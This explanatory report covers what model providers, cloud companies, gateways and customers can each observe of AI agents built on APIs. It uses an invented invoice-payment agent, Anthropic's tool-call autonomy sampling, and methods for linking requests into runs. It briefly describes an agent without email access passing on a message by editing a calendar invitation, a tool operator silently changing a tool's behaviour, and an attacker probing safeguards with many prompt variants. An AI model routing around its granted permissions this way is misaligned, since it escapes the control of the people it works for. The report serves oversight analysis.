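# What AI model providers can see of the agents their customers build

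## How an agent is built from API requests, and who holds the records

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that another company's program can use to send text to a model and get text back. In this report, these companies are called providers, and the organisations that hold accounts with them are called customers. Many customers use the API to build agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database search or a payment system.

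The provider runs the model, and the customer usually runs everything else on its own machines. The provider therefore receives an agent's work in pieces, often with nothing to show which pieces belong together or what happened between them. Anyone who oversees such an agent, or judges whether someone else's oversight is good enough, needs to know what the provider and the customer can each see.

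### One request, one reply

A request is a single call to a model, including its input and output. In the first example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's program sends the name of a model, a cap on the length of the reply, and a list of messages containing one short greeting. The API returns a small structured record with an identifier, the text of the reply, the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In this example, the input is 12 tokens and the output is 6.

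The basic request is stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A customer that wants a conversation has to store it and send all of it again with every new message. The customer therefore controls the history that the provider receives, and earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. Anthropic lets customers insert synthetic replies, which the customer writes and presents as the model's.

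Statelessness means that the model keeps no memory between requests, but the provider may still keep records. OpenAI, for instance, saves response objects for 30 days by default, though customers can turn this off. OpenAI and Anthropic will also store a conversation for customers that want it. At OpenAI, a customer can attach the identifier of the previous response or create a conversation object with a lasting identifier. Anthropic has a beta feature called message threads, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request. These features let the provider see which requests follow from which. But they are optional, and OpenAI bills the earlier text as input even when a customer chains its responses, so customers have little financial reason to switch.

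### From requests to an agent

To let a model use tools, the customer adds a list of them to the request, with a name, a description and the inputs that each one takes. The reply can then contain a tool call, a structured instruction such as "find purchase order 88213". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. Some other program has to carry out the instruction, and for most agents that program is the harness, the customer's software that sends requests, runs tools and decides what happens next. It works in a loop:

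1. The harness sends a request with the task and the list of tools.
2. The model's reply contains one or more tool calls, and its stop reason marks it as waiting for results.
3. The harness runs each tool.
4. The harness sends a new request, which holds the original messages, the model's reply and the tool results.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until a reply arrives with a different stop reason, in most cases because the model has produced a final answer.

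All the requests, tool executions and human decisions that belong to one task make up a run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness runs on the user's computer. Each new prompt is an exact copy of the previous one with the latest tool call and its result added at the end. Codex therefore keeps resending the early steps of a long task, and the total volume sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single instruction, so the history may outgrow what the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute, and the next prompt no longer begins with an exact copy of the last. Codex could have OpenAI store the history instead of resending it. Bolin explains that it doesn't, mainly to keep requests stateless and to serve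 customers under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions.

How much a provider can see of a tool depends on where the tool runs. Providers offer hosted tools, such as web search and code execution, which run on the provider's servers, and one request may set off several searches before any reply reaches the customer. But the vast majority of tool traffic at Anthropic goes to client-side tools, which customers write and run themselves. For those, the provider gets the tool's description and whatever result the harness returns, but never the code, so a tool named "send_payment" might move money or write a line to a test file.

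The harness also contains the customer's rules. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files expense claims, where the harness might include instructions to flag anything over a hundred dollars or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. If the customer writes such a rule into the prompt, the provider receives it with everything else in the request. The customer can also write the rule into its own program, which is more reliable because a program applies the rule as written, but then the provider doesn't receive the rule.

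### One invoice, twelve requests

For example, a wholesaler's accounts department might build an agent to pay supplier invoices. A planner, a model at provider A instructed to see each invoice through to payment, chooses the steps. A sub-agent, also at provider A but with its own instructions and history, checks suppliers. A cheaper model at provider B reads scanned pages. All the tools run on the wholesaler's servers, and a clerk must approve any payment above $5,000.

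An invoice for $7,400 arrives as a three-page scan. The harness then makes twelve requests, nine to provider A and three to provider B:

| Request | Goes to | What is new in the input | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, planner | The task and the list of tools | Tool call: read the invoice |
| 2–4 | B | One scanned page in each request | The text of that page |
| 5 | A, planner | The text of the invoice | Tool call: find the purchase order |
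| 6 | A, planner | The purchase order | Tool call: check the supplier |
| 7 | A, sub-agent | A new conversation, with the supplier's name and bank details | Tool call: fetch the supplier's file |
| 8 | A, sub-agent | The supplier's file | Tool call: list past payments |
| 9 | A, sub-agent | The past payments | A short report: the details match |
| 10 | A, planner | The sub-agent's report | Tool call: pay $7,400 |
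| 11 | A, planner | "Payment sent", with a reference number | Tool call: email the supplier |
| 12 | A, planner | "Email sent" | Final message: invoice settled |

The most important step of the run happens between requests 10 and 11 and involves no model. The harness holds the $7,400 payment because it is over the limit. The clerk sees the amount, the supplier and the sub-agent's report on a screen, and clicks to approve. The payment tool sends an instruction to the wholesaler's bank only after this approval. If the invoice had been for $4,000, the harness would have skipped the clerk, and provider A would have received the same words in request 11, "Payment sent".

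The other connections between the agent's parts are just as hard to see from outside. In the planner's history, "read the invoice" appears as a tool call with a result, which need not show that another company's model produced the text. The supplier check appears the same way. The sub-agent's three requests go to the same provider under the same account as the planner's, but they start with different instructions and contain none of the planner's history.

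The wholesaler is invented, but its agent is fairly ordinary. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 59% combined several models, and 68% ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in (the invoice agent makes ten requests before the clerk does). Finance and banking was among the leading fields, at 44%. In interviews, teams gave cost as one reason for mixing models, since a small model can handle the simple subtasks. Several models can come from one provider, so there is less evidence that the split between A and B is typical than there is for the rest of the example. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and the answers date from 2025, so the percentages give only a rough picture of common practice.

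### Who holds which records

Only the wholesaler can hold a record of the full run, including all twelve requests, the seven tool calls with what each tool actually did, and the clerk's decision with its time. Whether it has that record depends on what it chose to log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building a harness, supports this. Session state stays on local or external storage, and the harness can export its records to the customer's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for such data.

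Provider A receives nine requests and produces nine replies, across two separate histories. Provider B receives three scanned pages with no sign of what they are for. How long each provider keeps this material depends on its terms and the customer's settings.

Many customers buy access to models through a cloud company, which may receive their text instead of the provider. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that its own staff operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the provider has no access to the logs there or to customers' prompts and outputs. If the wholesaler bought provider A's model this way, provider A would see none of the nine requests. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic makes human safety review a condition of access to three Claude models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), but AWS keeps the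 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may review them itself, and does not pass them on to Anthropic.

Tool owners are the organisations whose services the tools reach, in this case the bank and the company that carries the email. The bank's ledger is the best evidence that $7,400 left the account, since the model's history contains only a sentence saying so. Some tool owners also enforce their own limits. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox that confines commands covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside services, have to supply their own guardrails.

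The end user is the person who works with the customer's product, in this case the clerk. End users are often the customer's own staff. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of users were internal staff and 40% were outside customers. Most end users have no account with the provider, which may not know who they are. The clerk has few records, perhaps some emails and an entry in the approval log under her name. But she may be the only one who knows why she approved the payment, or whether she read the report first.

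### When the provider runs the agent

Providers also sell finished agents, and they can see far more of what those agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and from agents that customers build on its public API. Anthropic can link Claude Code requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish, so it could measure how long the agent works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. For customers' agents, Anthropic had no reliable way to group independent requests into sessions, so it analysed individual tool calls and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

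In some products, the provider also runs the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which a customer defines an agent, starts a session and sends it messages. Anthropic runs the loop and keeps the full event history on its servers until the customer deletes it. Anthropic can also see sub-agents, because each one runs as a child thread of the same session, according to its *Threads* page.

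Suppose provider A offered a service like this and the wholesaler moved its planner and sub-agent there. The nine requests that now arrive as two unrelated histories would sit in one session, with a main thread and one child thread. Because it ran the harness, provider A could read the supplier check and the payment call as parts of one task. It would still lack the bank's ledger and provider B's records of the page reading, and it would have the clerk's approval only if the wholesaler passed it into the session.

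This difference matters for oversight because the provider sees the most agents but has the least complete record of any single run. It can compare traffic from thousands of customers and knows how its model tends to fail, so it is well placed to notice a pattern that no single customer would. Yet provider A receives the same call to pay $7,400 whether or not a clerk checks it, and whether the money goes to a real supplier, to a fraudster or nowhere because the wholesaler is testing its software. Anthropic reports that it cannot tell from its own traffic whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and that an agent that appears to act alone may have a human reviewer at a later step. An overseer who asks only the provider may therefore miss a theft or raise an alarm over a test. The wholesaler could settle these questions from its logs in minutes, if it kept them, but it sees only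 its own agent. In some cases the customer is also the one misusing the model, so an overseer who asks only the customer has to take the word of the party under examination.

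## Listing what the provider can and cannot see

An overseer needs a list of what the provider receives before judging whether the provider should have noticed a problem. Most of that list follows from how the API works, so it is much the same for any agent that runs on the customer's own servers. It changes when the customer buys access to the model through another company, or when the provider runs part of the agent.

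### What a request contains

A request consists of text and some facts about the request itself, such as the account that sent it and the time it arrived. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, provider A would have the following:

| What provider A receives | In the invoice run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the model) | "See each invoice through to payment" | Rules in the wholesaler's own program, such as the $5,000 limit |
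| Resent history | The planner's earlier steps | Whether the wholesaler changed or cut anything |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and inputs of the payment tool | What the tool's code does |
| Tool calls | Pay $7,400 to this supplier | Whether the harness ran the tool |
| Tool results | "Payment sent", with a reference number | Whether the bank moved the money |
| Account and API key | The wholesaler's account and one of its keys | Which person or program started the run |
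| Time | When requests 10 and 11 arrived | What happened in between |
| Token counts | The length of each request and reply | What the work was for |

The tool calls and the model's other replies are the most reliable items, because the model produced them on provider A's own servers. Everything in the input is the customer's account of what happened. Provider A can check the earlier replies in the history if it kept its own copies, but it has no independent record of what client-side tools returned.

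How much a tool call reveals depends on who designed the tool. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for several client-side tools, including one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. A call to that tool contains the command, so Anthropic can see, for example, which folder the agent is trying to delete. If a customer instead writes a tool called "run_job" that takes only a job number, the call reveals almost nothing about the job.

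Timing gives weaker hints. If request 11 arrives forty minutes after request 10, a person may have been reviewing the payment, but the bank's system may also have been slow, or the harness may have been waiting in a queue.

### What stays out of sight

Provider A can't tell from request 11 whether the payment tool ran. The planner needs a result before it can continue, but the harness can supply one without running the tool. Developers often fake results this way when they test software.

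A tool result can also be false when the customer is honest. Anthropic (2026), in a letter to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, warned about tools that run on other companies' servers. The operator of such a tool can change how it behaves after the customer has approved it, and the agent has no way to notice. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier check relied on an outside service, and that service began to confirm a fraudster's bank details. The wholesaler's logs and provider A's records would contain the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not expose it. Anthropic based this warning on its own security research rather than on observed incidents, so it is not evidence of how often such changes happen.

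The provider may also be unable to tell what the agent had permission to do. The same letter describes an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the request, this would look like an ordinary calendar edit. Whether the user would have allowed it often depends on context that the agent, and therefore the provider, doesn't have.

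The harness's code can change an action after the model outputs it. The planner might output an instruction to pay $7,400, and the wholesaler's program might deduct an early-payment discount before it instructs the bank. If an accountant later reviews the month's payments and reverses two of them, provider A won't learn of the reversals. It also doesn't see the three requests that went to provider B.

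The clerk's name reaches provider A only if the wholesaler includes it. OpenAI offers a partial substitute called a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user. It asks customers to create the identifier by hashing the person's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a code that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then block a person who repeatedly breaks its rules, rather than the whole company, without knowing who that person is. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products in which individual users interact with a model, but doesn't require them. For an agent, it may be unclear whom the identifier should stand for. For example, the invoice run might start when an email arrives at night, and the clerk might join only to approve the payment.

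Provider A also can't be sure whether the run is real or a test. Several of the riskiest groups of tool calls that Anthropic found on its API appeared to be security evaluations. Good tests closely imitate real work, so this problem gets harder as customers' tests improve.

### How the view changes with the route

So far, the wholesaler has sent its requests directly to provider A. The table below compares this with other routes, using Anthropic's Claude models as the main example. Other providers may have different arrangements.

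| Route | What the provider sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Every request and reply | What the customer's own program, tools and staff do |
| Cloud company runs the model (Amazon Bedrock) | No prompts or outputs | The whole conversation, which AWS processes |
| Cloud company handles the sale, provider runs the model (Claude Platform on AWS) | The same as through the direct API | The same as through the direct API |
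| Reseller or gateway | The text that the intermediary forwards | In many cases, which organisation or person is behind it |
| Hosted tools | The call, the execution and the result | Whether outside information, such as a web page, is true |
| Provider-hosted agent runtime | The whole session, including sub-agents | What the customer's own tools do, and work done elsewhere |
| Provider's own product, on the provider's servers | Whole sessions, including interruptions by the user | What people do with the work afterwards |

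#### Buying through a cloud company

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may keep some of the inputs and outputs on Bedrock to look for abuse, but it doesn't share them with the company that developed the model. This applies to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

These arrangements can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to share their data with the provider. AWS now describes that setting as legacy and shares no content with providers, whichever setting the customer has chosen. Customers who chose "provider_data_share" don't need to change it, so an overseer may still find it in an account and wrongly conclude that Anthropic has the records.

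A cloud company could instead send the provider a safety signal, meaning a limited alert without the text that triggered it. AWS said in an older version of its abuse-detection page that it might share with providers metrics from its classifiers (programs that sort content by type of harm), but not the prompts or outputs. The newer European edition has no such passage, so an overseer who wants to rely on these signals would need to ask AWS whether it still sends them.

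"We use Claude through AWS" can also refer to the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, where Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles access and billing. Both services appear on the customer's AWS bill, but Anthropic receives the full text only through this one, so an overseer needs the exact name of the service.

Anthropic lists a version of its platform on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. Customers can also reach Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to the company's most capable models, data retained when customers use Agent Platform stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic also explains there how customers turn on retention in Microsoft Foundry, but not which company then holds the data.

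#### Going through a gateway

A gateway is a service that passes a customer's requests on to models from several providers. The model needs the text of a request to answer it, so the provider still receives that text, but the provider may know less about the sender. If the gateway uses its own account with the provider, that account shows the gateway's name instead of the customer's.

Some gateways send the provider an identifier in place of the end user's missing identity. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that lets customers attach an identifier for each end user, which must not contain personal information. At OpenRouter, another gateway, all requests from a customer account that lack such an identifier share one identity. If a provider blocks that identity because of one person, it may cut off everyone else who shares it.

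The company running the gateway can see more than any provider behind it. If the wholesaler sent all twelve requests through one gateway, that company would receive both the scanned pages meant for provider B and the payment call from provider A's model. It still wouldn't see the clerk's approval or the bank's ledger. An overseer who asked only the two providers would miss the one outside company that handled every request.

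#### Letting the provider run tools

When a provider hosts a tool, it can see what the tool did without relying on the customer to report it. If provider A ran a web search to check the supplier's address, it would know that the search took place and which pages came back. It wouldn't know whether those pages were accurate or whether a fraudster had set them up.

A reply can include a call to a hosted tool that hasn't run yet. If Claude calls a hosted tool and a client-side tool at the same time, Anthropic returns the reply and runs the hosted tool only after the customer sends back the client-side tool's result. Anthropic can see this order, but someone reading a single saved reply may mistake a pending call for a finished one.

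The choice of cloud service also limits which tools the provider can run. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists the company's hosted web search, code execution and agent runtime among the features this version of Bedrock doesn't support. A customer that needs them has to build them or find them elsewhere.

#### Letting the provider run the agent

A provider-hosted runtime leaves a much fuller record. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer for its Managed Agents that shows every event in order, along with each tool call's inputs and results, how often each tool failed, and which files the agent wrote. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness may remove old messages from what the model reads, but Anthropic keeps them in a separate session log, where they remain recoverable.

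Whether the clerk's decision appears in that log depends on how the wholesaler connects its payment tool. In this runtime, Anthropic can receive a person's approval or refusal as a session event, with a time and an optional explanation for a refusal. These events apply to built-in tools and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. If the wholesaler writes the payment tool as a custom tool, the wholesaler's own program handles the call and may not send the approval to Anthropic. A recorded approval shows only that the wholesaler's program sent one, which it might have done automatically, without a clerk.

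Providers see a similar amount in their own products. One Anthropic analysis of Claude Code drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. But customers can also run Claude Code through Bedrock or Google Cloud. It then uses the customer's cloud credentials, and any data the cloud service retains stays in that cloud. Anthropic therefore may not be able to see a team's work even when the team uses Anthropic's own product.

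Some of the customers with the most sensitive data can't use the services that let the provider see the most. Managed Agents stores conversations and outputs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can't currently offer it with zero data retention or under the agreement that US health privacy law requires for patient data. For organisations that need certain US government security approvals or readiness for that law, Anthropic recommends AWS's Bedrock, where Anthropic sees no prompts or outputs. A hospital may have good reasons to follow that advice, but its overseer should then seek evidence from the hospital and AWS rather than Anthropic.

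### Three kinds of gap

A provider may lack information because nobody sent it, or because the provider didn't keep it or can't connect it with the rest of the run. In each case the provider can't say what happened, so these gaps can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

In the invoice run, Provider A never receives the clerk's approval or the bank's ledger, so it can't recover them by storing requests for longer or analysing them better. The wholesaler could send more, for instance by passing the approval into a hosted session, or keep its own trace, a structured record of the run's steps. The bank's ledger would still have to come from the bank or from the wholesaler's copy of its bank statements.

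If the wholesaler had zero data retention, provider A would receive its nine requests but not keep them. It would have the text while its model wrote each reply, and could check each request then. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for instance, real-time safety classifiers still run for customers temporarily exempt from data retention. But the provider could not look back at earlier requests or compare many of them. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. The provider may need to see the versions together to recognize the attack, because each may look harmless alone.

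The remedy for this gap is to keep the data for a limited time, either with the provider or in storage the customer controls. How much a company keeps can vary even within one cloud. For abuse detection on Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. If the wholesaler's agent paid a fraudster and no classifier flagged the conversation, AWS's abuse-detection records would include it if the agent ran on one of these Claude models, but not if it ran on one of these OpenAI models.

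The third gap, data kept but not linked, would remain even if provider A stored all nine requests. The planner's and the sub-agent's histories would still look unrelated, and they might be mixed in with thousands of other requests from the wholesaler. A shared run identifier would easily close this gap if the wholesaler's harness attached it to every request and provider A recorded it. Without one, provider A could look for matching text. The report in the sub-agent's last reply appears again in the planner's next request, which suggests a connection, though a similar report might appear in other runs.

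Suppose the $7,400 did go to a fraudster, and an overseer asks provider A why it noticed nothing. Under zero data retention, provider A might have no text to examine. With retention, it could find the payment call but might not find the earlier supplier check. With retention and linking, it could read both and see that the sub-agent accepted the wrong bank details. It still couldn't tell whether the clerk read the sub-agent's report before she approved the payment, because nobody sent it that information.

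The same record can also be missing for different reasons at different companies. If the wholesaler used Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, the nine requests would never be sent to Anthropic, while AWS would have them for up to 30 days. Asking Anthropic to keep its data longer would not help. The overseer would have to ask the wholesaler for the requests, or ask AWS before the 30 days ran out.

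## Measuring customers' agents from single tool calls

A provider that can't link requests into runs can still study each request separately. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had Claude rate them for risk, autonomy and human involvement. It also examined its own product, Claude Code, where it has complete sessions.

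The results from the API are mostly reassuring. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

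These figures describe single tool calls, and the shares of agents or tasks could be very different. An overseer could easily misread the figures to mean that four in five agents have safeguards, or that fewer than one task in a hundred does something permanent.

### How Claude rated the calls

Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This let it treat each tool call as a step in an agent's work without knowing how the customer had built the rest of the system. Claude rated each call along with its context, including the system prompt and the re-sent history, which can cover much of the run so far.

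Claude scored each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was working independently. Because much of the scoring relied on Claude's general judgment, Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

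Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though one very large trade could be far riskier than that average. Anthropic also left out groups with too few distinct calls or too few customers, so a harmful use by a single customer might not appear in the analysis, however serious it was. Finding such a case takes methods designed to detect misuse.

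For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customer data, so they validated the ratings against internal data where possible. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. A conversation may contain a person's words even when nobody is directing the agent, such as when the agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

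That is reasonable for human involvement that shows up in a request, but some involvement doesn't show up. For example, Claude would probably rate the planner's call to pay the $7,400 invoice as having no human involved, because the clerk doesn't appear in the request. The true share of calls with a human involved could therefore be higher than 73% as well as lower.

The 80% figure for safeguards has the same weakness, since the wholesaler's $5,000 limit is in its own program. The 0.8% figure depends on whether Claude can tell from the request that an action is permanent. Some of those actions may also have been tests that changed nothing. A larger sample wouldn't fix any of these problems, because chance variation is already tiny with almost a million calls.

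### Busy agents count for more

Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so an agent that made many calls had more chances to enter the sample. Suppose a provider's customers run 10 coding agents that make 1,000 calls each and 90 customer service agents that make 20 calls each. The coding agents are 10% of the agents but make 10,000 of the 11,800 calls, or about 85%.

This can distort the figures for oversight too. If a person supervises every coding agent and nobody supervises the service agents, about 85% of the calls in a random sample would have a human involved, even though 90% of the deployments run without supervision. The sample would instead understate the share of supervised deployments if customers watched their less active agents closely and left the busy ones unsupervised.

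Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents software engineering because coding agents often edit files again and again. The figure of nearly 50% is therefore coding's share of tool calls, and its share of deployments could be much lower. Anthropic could partly correct for this, without linking any runs, by giving each customer account equal weight. But a company with thirty agents would then count the same as a company with one, and a gateway's account might cover hundreds of companies.

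Data from the gateway OpenRouter suggest that the measured share of agent tasks and coding depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or requests. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.1% of its requests between June and October 2026. Agent tasks and coding together made up 66.5% of the tokens. Requests averaged roughly 48,000 tokens for agent tasks and 61,000 for coding, against about 9,500 for everything else. Dividing each group's tokens by its average request length suggests that agent tasks and coding made up only about a quarter of the requests.

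Even a count of tasks can be wrong when requests aren't linked. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of one of Anthropic's regular reports on how people use Claude, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's analysis labels as distinct tasks. One long coding job could therefore be counted as many small ones. This account is secondhand, so an overseer should check Anthropic's own report before relying on it.

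### From calls to runs

An overseer usually wants to know how often a whole task goes wrong or includes an irreversible step. The rate for single calls is a poor guide to either.

If 1,000 runs make 50 tool calls each and 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, there are 400 irreversible calls. The share of runs containing at least one could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the irreversible calls fill eight runs, to 40%, if each is in a different run. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 33% of runs would contain at least one, because the chance that all 50 calls in a run were reversible would be 0.992^50, or about 67%.

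The range depends heavily on how long runs are. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), a study of a workshop on agents for people who curate scientific data, counted 5,816 tool calls in 153 Claude Code sessions, or about 38 per session. The table uses that average alongside three round numbers:

| Calls per run | Lowest possible share of runs with an irreversible action | Share if calls are independent | Highest possible share |
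|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 8% |
| 38 | 0.8% | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 33% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 80% | 100% |

These figures assume that all runs are equally long. If some are much longer than the rest, the lowest possible share drops below 0.8%, because a few very long runs could contain all the irreversible calls.

The figures in the middle column aren't a best guess either, because calls in the same run are rarely independent. The invoice agent makes seven tool calls per run, and one of them, near the end, is an email to the supplier, so every completed run includes an irreversible action. Agents like this spread irreversible actions across many runs, while an agent that sends meeting reminders all day could put hundreds of them in a single run. A large provider probably serves both kinds of agent, and without linking calls from the same run, it can't tell how much each kind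 contributes to the 0.8%.

The figure for human involvement has the same problem. If 27% of calls have no apparent human involvement and runs are equally long, the share of runs with at least one such call could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. The percentages also don't show how many of the irreversible actions had no human involvement. It could be all or none of them, since they make up only 0.8% of calls. An overseer would probably care more about that number than about either percentage alone.

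### What complete sessions add

In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow the same users over time and watch how they supervised the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

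Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked. Almost all of this work is programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. A clerk who sees a payment go out has no equally quick way to find out that the bank details were wrong.

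Anthropic found a similar-looking pattern on its API. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Another is that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Anthropic couldn't test the second explanation because it can't measure how experienced the users of its customers' agents are.

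Based on these findings, Anthropic argued against rules requiring a human to approve every action. It thinks such rules would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. The argument is fairly strong for coding, where Anthropic had whole sessions to study, but weaker for agents like the wholesaler's, because single calls can't show whether anyone was watching or could have stepped in.

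Complete sessions also show how much supervision can differ for the same kind of output. In the Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. The median session in Claude Code contained one human prompt.

### What other studies could observe

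OpenAI has studied its own products in a similar way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to analyse Codex, so researchers didn't have to read users' messages. They measured how long agents ran and how many each person ran at once, and found that more than 10% of users ran at least three at once at some point each week. They also checked some of their labels against OpenAI's personnel records. The classifier that sorted users by type of work put over 90% of the engineers in that check in the developer group.

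This study covered people using OpenAI's products, so it doesn't measure the agents that customers build on the API. Its results still suggest caution about treating every tool call as a sign of an agent. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, and Johnston and colleagues note that some of these were part of simple conversations. Nearly 40% of Codex turns used no tool at all.

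A gateway covers many providers but may record much less about each request. Borri and colleagues' main dataset from OpenRouter covers more than 400 models, with one record for each anonymised user, day and model. They counted tokens as agentic if the model's response ended in a tool call. By that measure, the agentic share rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. This is strong evidence that agents now account for most of the text passing through OpenRouter, which the researchers estimate handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. It is weaker evidence about the number of tasks, because an agent that resends its history at every step uses far more tokens than a person asking one question. Daily totals also can't show which tool calls belonged to the same run.

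Researchers can also study the tools without access to any provider's traffic. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol and estimated their popularity from download counts. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible, since most changes to a file can be undone.

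Stein's method works across providers and needs no customer data, and it was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities to monitor tools for financial transactions. But a download only shows that someone installed a tool, not whether an agent ever called it, and the data wouldn't include the wholesaler's unpublished payment tool. Stein also points out that a study of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, listed the websites the agent visited most but not what it was allowed to do there.

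Studies that start from customers' records can show what happened after the model replied. In *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a software analytics vendor combined activity records from Claude Code with data from GitHub, where developers store and review code. The vendor could therefore compare how long an agent worked with what happened to the code. It found that the longest-running 0.1% of agents worked for more than an hour. Pan and colleagues used 306 survey responses and 20 interviews to study in more depth how customers design their agents, but they relied on what people chose to report.

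*Agents for Everyone*, the workshop study, had complete session records, so it could count failures by session instead of by call. It found at least one recognised type of failure in 75 of its 153 sessions, or 49%. The study was small and covered one group of people learning to use agents, so this figure can't represent agents in general. Anthropic sampled about 170 times as many tool calls, but it can't calculate the share of sessions with failures for customers' agents until it can tell which calls belong to the same session.

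## Linking separate requests into one agent run

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. It has since added several features that could help, and OpenAI can now recognise some continued conversations well enough to stop them. But neither company appears to have a general way to find every request in a customer's run. Some possible methods are documented practice, and others are inferred from how the APIs work.

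Counting pairs makes the methods easier to compare. Any two requests from the same run form a pair, and a method finds the pair if it puts both requests in the same group. Provider A receives nine of the invoice agent's requests, which form 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). An ideal method would find all 36 and group none of the nine requests with requests from other runs.

| Method | What providers document | Pairs found, out of 36 |
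|---|---|---|
| Conversation state kept by the provider | OpenAI recognises some continued conversations and can stop them | 18, or 36 in a provider-hosted session |
| End-user identifier | OpenAI and Anthropic accept one to help trace abuse | 36, mixed with the same person's other runs |
| Run identifier | The safety identifiers have a different purpose | 36 |
| Matching histories | Anthropic checks histories, but to protect its models' reasoning | 18, or 10 if the harness shortens the history |
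| Tool-call identifiers | They connect a tool's result to the call that asked for it | 18 |
| Trace headers | Anthropic exports traces to customers | 36, if the whole run shares one trace |
| Grouping by account, time and content | OpenAI counts risky requests by organisation | Up to 36, with some wrong links |

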